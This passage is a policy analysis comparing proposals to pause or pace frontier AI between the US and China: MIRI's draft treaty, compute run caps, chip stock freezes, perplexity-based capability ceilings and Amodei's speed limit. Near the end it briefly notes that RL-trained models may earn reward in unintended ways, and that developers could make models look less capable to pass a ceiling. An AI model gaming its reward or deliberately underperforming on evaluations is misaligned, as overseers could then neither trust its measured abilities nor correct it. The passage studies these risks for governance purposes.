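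The ban's threshold was below the frontier when it was proposed, since training DeepSeek's V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

### Chips, factories and research

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, house it in a declared facility and register its chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but small clusters would have to be moved to bigger sites and used remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

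Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could generally sell AI chips to one another, but Washington and Beijing would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking machines, even within one country. The United States could therefore continue to keep advanced lithography machines out of China, and China would gain the power to block ASML's sales to new factories in the United States.

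The draft also restricts research that would make general models much more capable, make them much cheaper to train, or allow training to be spread across many sites. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a halt cannot work without these limits.

The same article covers research on better AI chips and better ways of making them. That would be a serious constraint on China, because Huawei is counting on new designs to narrow the gap with Nvidia. Nvidia would also have to stop improving its chips, but Huawei might be unable to catch up. Under the draft, a technical body would decide whether matching an existing foreign chip counts as restricted research.

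The MIRI team thinks it is possible to check on AI research because few people can do it. The published credits for six leading models list about 2,700 people, and the team estimates that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Only about 540 of the people credited worked on the three Chinese models. Companies differ in whom they credit, but interviews and employment checks would probably fall mostly on people who work for American companies. Studies of how to verify limits on research, such as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), could also help people who want to break those limits.

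### Two vetoes

The treaty's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus. The technical body beneath it would run inspections and could adjust definitions and thresholds, but either government could overrule it. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

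This protects each side against the other loosening the limits, but it also makes them hard to tighten, because a government that was doing well under an outdated cap could block an update. The two governments would also have to agree on every surprise inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring the technical body to share everything it collects with both governments, which would also keep gathering their own intelligence.

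A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. For the United States, that would mean giving up most of the world's AI compute. If a state raced for superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military force. The MIRI team doubts that exit rules can stop a determined government, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

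The arrangement would also need to include Taiwan, where TSMC is based. MIRI suggests copying the agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

### What a run cap takes away

MIRI's draft mainly caps the size of each training run. It does not limit the total number of chips, although the council may later agree to limit annual production. The nearest equivalent in nuclear arms control is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped the yield of any single underground test at 150 kilotons.

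A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by 2026 standards. If an H100 averages 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, about 40% of its peak speed, a thousand of them reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days for the same number of chips because they assume 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 50% of peak speed.

Either way, both countries have far more chips than one such run needs. The table uses the slower speed and the rough totals from earlier sections, 20 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 3.3 million for China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and lists thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

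| Run cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a month | Share of Chinese compute | Share of American compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10^27 | 1 million | 30% | 5% |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, any serious Chinese developer could do the largest legal training run as easily as Google could. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, China could do three runs of that size at a time if it used nearly all its chips, while the United States could do 20. Only a high cap leaves the United States much of its advantage in training.

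The low cap also cuts American developers back further than Chinese ones. It is a five-hundredth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 and a sixty-sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, but about a quarter of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking. If training runs are equal, the compute ratio in the lag formula is one, and the formula gives no lag between new models.

Older models would still differ, though, and they would be better than anything a developer could train from scratch under the cap. The American lead would last unless Chinese developers found a way to narrow it, such as distillation. Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per token for each parameter it uses, and DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters at a time. Training such a model on 4 billion tokens, which was enough to distil R1, would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the level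 at which monitoring begins. The 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so American inspectors could refuse that run. Chinese developers could therefore close part of the gap legally, unless American companies blocked access to their models.

A run cap does nothing to reduce the American advantage in deployment, which would stay at six to twelve times as many AI workers.

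The research ban, if it works, would also stop extra chips from helping either country improve its general models. Without it, developers could run any number of experiments below the cap, and by the square-root rule a country with nine times the compute would do research about three times as fast.

### What a stock freeze takes away

A stock freeze, by contrast, preserves the American lead in both training and deployment at its size on the day of signing, and it stops China from closing the gap by building more compute.

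A freeze on chip stocks would not by itself stop models from improving. If the United States put its whole stock of 20 million H100-equivalents into one training run for a month, the run would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, some 40 times the size of Grok 4's. China could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in the same way. No country would use all its chips like this, but today's stocks leave plenty of room for larger runs. A stock freeze would therefore halt development only if combined with a cap on the size of training runs or some other limit.

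In the short run, the United States would give up more chips than China under a freeze. If the American stock would otherwise double in 2027, the United States would forgo 20 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei's output for 2026 is about 750,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that American firms would make at least 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese firms in 2026, up from at least 20 times in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations expected Huawei's output to be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. Until Chinese production increases sharply, a freeze would therefore stop the American lead from widening.

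A freeze on the stock of AI chips would not idle China's chip factories, because the chips last only a few years and would need replacing. If Chinese firms rent 30% of their compute abroad, they have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at home. If those chips last four years, the firms would need to replace about 575,000 H100-equivalents a year, or three quarters of Huawei's 2026 output. The production limits that MIRI's council could adopt would allow this replacement and a "modest expansion" for approved uses.

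If a freeze lets countries replace old chips, the unit it is measured in matters. CSIS estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. That is a ratio of about three to one, but the ratio of compute is larger because American chips are much faster on average. Suppose a treaty froze the number of chips but let each country replace old ones with its own best. If the Americans switched entirely to B300s and the Chinese to Ascend 950s, which are a seventh as fast, the ratio of compute would reach about 22 to 1. A freeze measured in H100-equivalents would prevent that.

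### Proportional and equal caps

Governments could also let chip stocks grow under a rule. A proportional cap would fix the ratio between the two countries' stocks, and an equal cap would set the same ceiling for both. The table applies several rules to the same rough stock estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, and ignores chips that wear out.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
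| Stock freeze | 20 | 3.3 | 6 to 1 |
| Proportional cap, after both stocks double | 40 | 6.6 | 6 to 1 |
| Each country may add 1 million a year, after five years | 25 | 8.3 | 3 to 1 |
| Equal cap of 20 million, after five years in which China adds 750,000 a year | 20 | 7.1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Equal cap of 3.3 million | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 to 1 |

Under a proportional cap, China could keep building, but if both countries' stocks doubled, the absolute gap would double too, from about 17 million to 33 million. Any secret project would also have more chips to draw on every year, which is what shortens agreements in Gan's model.

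An equal cap at China's present level would require the United States to switch off five sixths of its chips. A cap at the American level would immediately stop the United States from expanding its stock, while China could keep adding chips. At Huawei's 2026 rate of output, China would need about 22 years to reach that cap, though its factories will probably expand. Equal yearly additions would favour China, despite sounding fair, because a million extra chips would raise China's total by 30% and America's by 5%.

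The US rule on H200 exports resembles a proportional cap in that it limits Chinese purchases to half of American ones, but it covers only that chip. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that it does nothing to protect the American advantage in total compute. A 2:1 rule on all new chips would pull the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute towards 2:1. If the United States added 20 million H100-equivalents and China 10 million, the ratio would fall from 6:1 to 3:1 after one round of purchases.

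### Counting chips

MIRI's team would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and measuring them afterwards may be too late. Developers can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and monitors can check the total from the chips used. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds that a state could probably never prove it had deleted a dangerous model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

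Chips depend on a handful of companies, including TSMC, ASML and the three firms that produce nearly all high-bandwidth memory. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

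Epoch AI has also used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller or unknown owners. Their count of Chinese chips is a quarter of CSIS's, probably in part because the two counts include different kinds of chips. A treaty that froze each country's stock would have to settle such differences on the first day, and each million H100-equivalents in dispute would change China's total by about 30%.

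A run cap needs a less exact count, but its inspectors have to find smaller sites. MIRI's team expects inspectors to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding clusters below 100 may become quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly think that as the thresholds fell, finding undeclared chips would become impossible first, while inspectors could still monitor declared chips and track new ones. MIRI concedes that nobody can reliably monitor its limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

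Checking what chips do is harder than counting them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough for governments, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run involved. MIRI's team thinks secure on-chip controls could take two to five years to develop. Until then, its draft would station inspectors in data centres, with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. But both governments would have to let a rival's inspectors into data centres that hold customers' data and military secrets. An article in War on the Rocks adds that verification cannot create a mutual interest in restraint.

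### Better methods under a fixed cap

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year, by a factor of three to 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. If that continued under the treaty, a run of 10^24 FLOP would eventually produce a model as good as one that took S times as much compute when the treaty began. The lag formula gives the wait, with S in place of the compute gap and the yearly gain from better methods in place of total growth. The table applies the formula to three models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

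| Model to match | S | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 | 16 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 46 months | 22 months | 12 months |
| Grok 4 | 500 | 68 months | 32 months | 18 months |

The estimates in months are rough, because training compute is an imperfect guide to ability, as the small gap in ability between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking shows. But even at the slowest rate, a halt that relied on the cap alone would fail within a few years, and MIRI wants one that could last decades.

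The threshold already allows more capable models than it did when MIRI explained it in November 2025. MIRI then expected a treaty to take effect in one to two years, and the first of those years has passed. A run of 10^24 FLOP today is equivalent to roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP with late-2025 methods if methods have since improved threefold, and to 6 × 10^25, almost the size of GPT-5's run, if they have improved 60-fold. MIRI set the cap below the frontier partly to allow for such improvements.

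The council could also lower the thresholds later. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, keeping the capabilities of permitted models constant would mean lowering the training ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half. With 60-fold yearly gains, both changes would have to happen within about a year. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter, and MIRI's team calls monitoring them morally undesirable, whether or not it would work.

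Companies and independent groups are publishing better ways to split one training run among separate sites, so many small clusters that each stay within the limit could together train a model that none of them could train alone. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit and asking intelligence agencies to look for joint runs. He admits that lower limits make tracking more intrusive. The draft treaty restricts research into distributed training.

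So the run cap depends on the research ban. MIRI's other safeguards also rely on the ban mostly holding. The approved list keeps new methods out of monitored runs, and the technical body would test models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to see whether abilities were gradually increasing. Governments could learn from these tests that the thresholds were out of date, but both would still have to agree to lower them.

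A research ban is hardest to enforce when AI can do the research. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have to monitor small clusters too. MIRI's team judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously able to do such research. If that has changed, the treaty would also need limits on deployment, which would reduce the advantage that a cap on training runs leaves to the United States.

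### The Washington Naval Treaty

States have agreed to unequal limits before. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference in 1921 by naming ships that each country would stop building or scrap, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. It also stopped nearly all building of such ships for ten years, so it combined a stock freeze with a proportional cap.

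MIRI's team cites the treaty as a precedent for limits below what states already have, since its members scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty's rule for cruisers, which are smaller warships, resembles a run cap because it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies responded by building many cruisers at or near the maximum, and a later treaty had to limit their total tonnage. A run cap on its own would give developers the same reason to do many runs just below the cap.

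Many Japanese naval officers resented their country's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan, no longer willing to accept it, announced that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936 after about 14 years. If China came to believe in the 2030s that it could build more than its share, it would have a similar reason to leave a proportional cap.

The comparison makes a freeze look easier for China to accept than it would be. Japan's navy could have 60% of the American tonnage, while a freeze at nine to one would give China 11% of American compute. Japan could also keep its smaller fleet close to home. 19FortyFive, an online defence magazine, argues that the treaty conceded Japan superiority in its own region, where either the American or the British navy would have struggled to win. China would gain no similar regional advantage in compute, because American chips can be used to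 serve users or attack networks anywhere. The same article questions whether the United States would now make China a similar concession. The naval powers also wanted to save money, whereas American companies are spending freely on data centres.

### The SALT I freeze

The Interim Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972 is closer to a stock freeze, because it froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, but Washington insisted on including offensive missiles. The talks also produced a treaty on missile defences.

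The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. It had roughly 1,600 land-based launchers, including those under construction, compared with 1,054 for the United States, and it could build up to 950 submarine launchers, compared with 710. Neither side could start building new land-based silos, and each could add submarine launchers only by retiring older ones. Both could modernise their launchers within set size limits, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

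The agreement didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs), which made up for its smaller number of launchers. Soviet engineers then did the same with bigger missiles. According to the OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's history office, these improved missiles became a real threat to the Minuteman, America's land-based missile force. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, calls the decision not to limit MIRVs the "MIRV mistake" and concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race.

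A freeze on the number of chips would repeat this mistake if it did not limit each chip's performance, and so would a freeze on H100-equivalents if it did not limit training methods. MIRI's draft bans research on both, so it is much broader than the 1972 agreement. It also has no end date, whereas the 1972 agreement gave the two superpowers five years to negotiate something better.

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their arms agreement, they were roughly equal in strategic strength, with the Soviet lead in launchers offsetting the American lead in warhead technology. The United States now leads China in both compute and model quality, so China has less to offset the American lead. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country has enough to destroy its rival, whereas more chips keep adding AI workers. Soviet missiles with multiple warheads entered service about five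 years after the American ones, but AI methods can spread between the United States and China in months, so neither side would long keep an advantage gained from methods the treaty left unrestricted.

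## A freeze set by model capability

A run cap weakens as methods improve, because the same number of FLOP produces a better model every year. A capability-based freeze avoids this by limiting the models themselves. Developers may use any chips and methods they like, provided that no model scores above an agreed level on an agreed measure. Better methods then make a permitted model cheaper to train without raising the limit on its capability.

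This kind of freeze does not restrict chips, so the American lead in compute would grow or shrink much as it would without a deal. Its effect on the gap in model quality depends on where the limit is set and whether it changes.

### Where the limit sits

| Design | Whom it binds first | Gap in model quality |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling at today's American level | American developers | Closes in about six to 12 months |
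| Each country frozen at its own level | Both, on the same day | Becomes permanent |
| Common ceiling that rises as safeguards improve | American developers | Closes while the ceiling holds, reopens when it rises |
| Limit on the speed of improvement | The country that improves faster | Stays the same in ability, grows in months |

A common ceiling at the American level stops American developers on the day it takes effect, while Chinese developers can continue until they reach it. If the lag is six months, that takes them about six months at their present speed, or about a year if they slow down as they run out of American work to copy, as in Gan's model. The two countries then have equally good models, but the United States can still run six to twelve times as many copies.

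Washington would give up its whole lead in model quality but keep its lead in compute. That would be a small loss if Parrack is right that the lead in quality is easy to copy or steal. Beijing would do better on model quality than under the other designs, though it would lose any chance of overtaking.

Negotiators would also have to decide which American model sets the level, since American companies have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. If the best public model sets it, the companies have to shelve the stronger ones. If the best unreleased model sets it, China has more catching up to do and has to trust an American description of a model it has never seen.

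Freezing each country at its own level gives developers on both sides a reason to rush their current training runs before the treaty takes effect. Afterwards, American developers would have nobody ahead of them to copy, while Chinese developers could improve cheaply by distilling American models that stay on sale, so most of the policing would fall on China. If Goldstein and Salib are right that Beijing will refuse a permanent second place, it would find this design the hardest to accept.

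If the treaty raises the ceiling in steps, American developers have to stop again at each one. Suppose both countries have reached the ceiling when the treaty raises it. At Parrack's 1.9-fold American advantage in research speed, a step that takes American developers S months takes Chinese developers 1.9 × S months, so the Americans reach the new ceiling 0.9 × S months earlier. That lead is less than three months if the step takes American developers three months, and nearly eleven months if it takes them a year. China does better with small steps and long waits between them. Copying would shorten the American lead whatever the size of the step.

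Measuring the gap in time becomes misleading under a limit on the speed of progress. On Epoch AI's index, a 12-point gap is a six-month lag when the frontier advances 24 points a year, roughly its 2026 pace. If a treaty held both countries to six points a year, the same gap would be a two-year lag, although Chinese models would be no further behind in ability.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a capability ceiling that rises as safeguards improve. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say they want to keep building smarter AI under such a ceiling. Constantin reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying the limits could also rise as people's own abilities grow.

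Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He concludes that progress is easiest to follow by tracking how well models predict. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, with each developer committing not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

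Under that arrangement, a developer that was good at monitoring could cross a limit before its rivals. If the United States and China adopted the same rule, a developer in either country might have a stronger model ready but have to wait because its monitoring was behind. A treaty that raised the limit for both countries at once would remove the advantage of better monitoring, and with it much of each side's reason to improve.

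### How perplexity works

To measure perplexity, testers take text that the model has not seen in training and record the probability it gave to each token, or fragment of text, that actually came next. They then average the logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigned probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% to three successive tokens in a text, its loss is about 1.07 and its perplexity about 2.9. Its average uncertainty was about the same as that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one. Researchers use loss and perplexity almost interchangeably because each can be calculated from the other.

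Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has tested its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, according to Pachocki's essay. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

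A small change in loss covers an enormous change in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Negotiators who set a limit at a loss of 0.70 would not know which abilities they were allowing.

To enforce a perplexity ceiling, a developer would test each new model after pre-training and stop developing any whose loss was below the limit. The result would seldom be a surprise. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws, the regular relationships between the size of a training run and its results, roughly predict how capable a run will make a model. When pre-training drove most progress, regulators could therefore see advances coming, and could also watch for them in purchases of chips and energy. The ceiling would keep some of this foresight, but only for the gains from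 pre-training.

### Seven times faster since early 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It began to fall steeply with GPT-5.3.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the data give a speedup of four to ten times. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

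The speed-up matters when negotiators decide how far apart to set the limits in a rising ceiling. If the limits were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would have needed more than two years to get from one to the next at the old pace, but would need less than four months at the new one. That would leave little time to show that safeguards have improved.

Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was most likely catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pre-training, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of spare chips. SemiAnalysis also says OpenAI had trouble with pre-training and had since fixed it. If catching up is the whole explanation, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research.

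Anthropic's figures give this account some support. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If AI's growing share of the research were the main cause, one would expect the decline to speed up about equally at both companies.

The speed-up does not appear in broader measures such as Epoch's index and METR's own capability index. On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use long answers, and getting better at this can raise test results while perplexity hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from that kind of improvement in some periods and from pre-training in others. If the researchers are right,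 a limit on loss and a limit on test scores would have stopped OpenAI at quite different times.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

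Developers measure loss after pre-training, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement in models' capabilities. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

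A ceiling at a loss of 0.90 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models of 2025, so reinforcement learning and other post-training drove 18 months of improvement that a perplexity ceiling would not have caught.

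Kaplan's other two objections concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change the measured result without changing the model's real ability, for example by changing how they set up training or format the test. If a ceiling applied only to pre-training, they would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained this way may learn to earn its reward in ways its developers did not intend.

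Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much the first objection matters. He measured how scores on Epoch's index varied with base-model perplexity and release date across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models of equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About 52% of the progress would therefore have continued under a fixed perplexity, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the result carries over to the closed American models, a ceiling would at most halve the speed of progress.

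Ivanov's result may not carry over to an actual ceiling, because developers would move people and chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which would probably speed up the other half of progress. Ivanov is unsure how far the result applies once pre-training is closed off, but he adds that halving the speed is better than doing nothing. Either way, a perplexity ceiling alone would be a form of pacing rather than a halt.

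A ceiling on perplexity would probably help whichever of the United States and China has more chips. Chinese developers could reach the ceiling, and competition would then shift to reinforcement learning, where extra compute would matter a great deal and distillation would help less. The gap in what the models can do could persist or grow even after the perplexity gap closed.

Other researchers accept these weaknesses but still want to use perplexity. Ajeya Cotra calls it a natural metric to track and set limits around. Another METR employee, speaking personally, prefers it to compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of each chip. Mowshowitz thought perplexity missed at least half the picture but was still highly useful. He complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative. Kaplan's post partly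 addresses this complaint by proposing to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others.

That mixture would be harder to game, but the result would depend more on judgement. METR had unusual access when it spent part of the autumn assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which is one of the things Kaplan wants to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

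### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan warns that nobody can compare the levels, only the slopes. A developer can still use its private scale to show that it has stopped at its own level, or how fast it is improving, but a common ceiling needs one scale for all developers.

Building one looks feasible. Ivanov tested his 19 models on web pages, code and other material published after all of them had finished training, and he adjusted the results for the different ways models split text into tokens. His main result barely changed with the choice of text, although individual datasets sometimes gave different results. This also weakens a criticism of OpenAI's chart by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher. Ord argued that measuring on code makes recent models look better than they are, because developers now train them more heavily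 on code.

But Ivanov could do this only because anyone can download the models. American officials could run the same test on China's open models without asking Beijing, while Chinese officials cannot run it on Claude or GPT. A common ceiling would therefore require American companies to grant more new access than Chinese ones, except where Chinese developers also hold models back.

American companies are reluctant to give that access even at home. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Pachocki admitted that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models shows competitors where the company stands. But a loss figure reveals much less than a training method, which is an advantage of perplexity over a broader assessment. Kaplan favours placing outside evaluators inside the companies. For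 a treaty, some of them would have to be Chinese officials at American companies and American officials at Chinese ones.

Under a ceiling, developers would also have a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. With today's benchmarks they want high scores, so the worry is that they train on the test questions. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives probability zero to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. Developers would look for subtler methods, and a government that wanted its models to pass inspection might not discourage them.

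### Amodei's speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes limiting the speed of AI development through a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit models to mandatory testing, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include a wider effort to pace the frontier.

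The speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period a great deal. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a voluntary trial of the idea. Landymore reports that the company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure its model weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment.

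A waiting period delays a developer by less than its full length, because the developer can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, then during a 75-day wait the developer does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 25 days. In a 14-day wait it loses less than five. Over six generations, the 14-day waits add up to a loss of about four weeks, compared with the 84 days Häggström got by counting every day of waiting as lost.

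The forecaster Eli Lifland reached similar results with a much more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The rule would then delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Keeping to 14 days would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pre-training would gain only two or three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

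If only American developers had to wait, these delays would shrink the American lead. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, a two-month delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead, and a five-month delay could use up all of it. Chinese developers would also be set back somewhat, since they learn from American models, which would arrive later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and therefore an agreement with China.

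An agreement would have to define "frontier". If it means the best model in the world, the rule would apply to American companies and leave Chinese ones free until they caught up. If it means the best model in each country, companies in both would have to wait. The country whose AI does more of the research would still lose more time, so the gap would probably narrow a little. Inspectors could not check compliance from outside, since a model writing code for a customer uses the same chips in the same way as one writing code for its successor. They would have to work inside the companies or see records of what every copy of the model was doing.

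### One copy or a whole deployment

A ceiling on capability requires a way to measure how capable a system is, and the result depends partly on the computation behind it. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results that Mowshowitz quotes in another post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A treaty that set the ceiling at 80% on this test would allow Astra with the standard setup but prohibit it with the adapted one.

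The setup is software, but the time a model spends on a problem also matters. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, partly because it reasons at length before it answers, which takes more computation per question.

More copies help as well, most of all when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests. If one copy solves a problem with probability p, then n independent copies solve it at least once with probability

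1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose both countries have the same model, which solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. The United States has enough compute for 90 attempts at each problem, and China has enough for ten.

| | Attempts | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, either country | 1 | 5% |
| China's deployment | 10 | 40% |
| American deployment | 90 | 99% |

Copies of a model make many of the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less than they would if the mistakes were independent. Even so, two countries with identical models can differ greatly in what they can get done.

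Suppose the treaty bans systems that solve more than half of such problems. Testing one copy would favour the United States, because both countries would pass easily and the United States would go on solving nearly all the problems. Counting the whole deployment would favour China, which would pass, while the United States would fail unless it stopped at 13 of its 90 attempts per problem.

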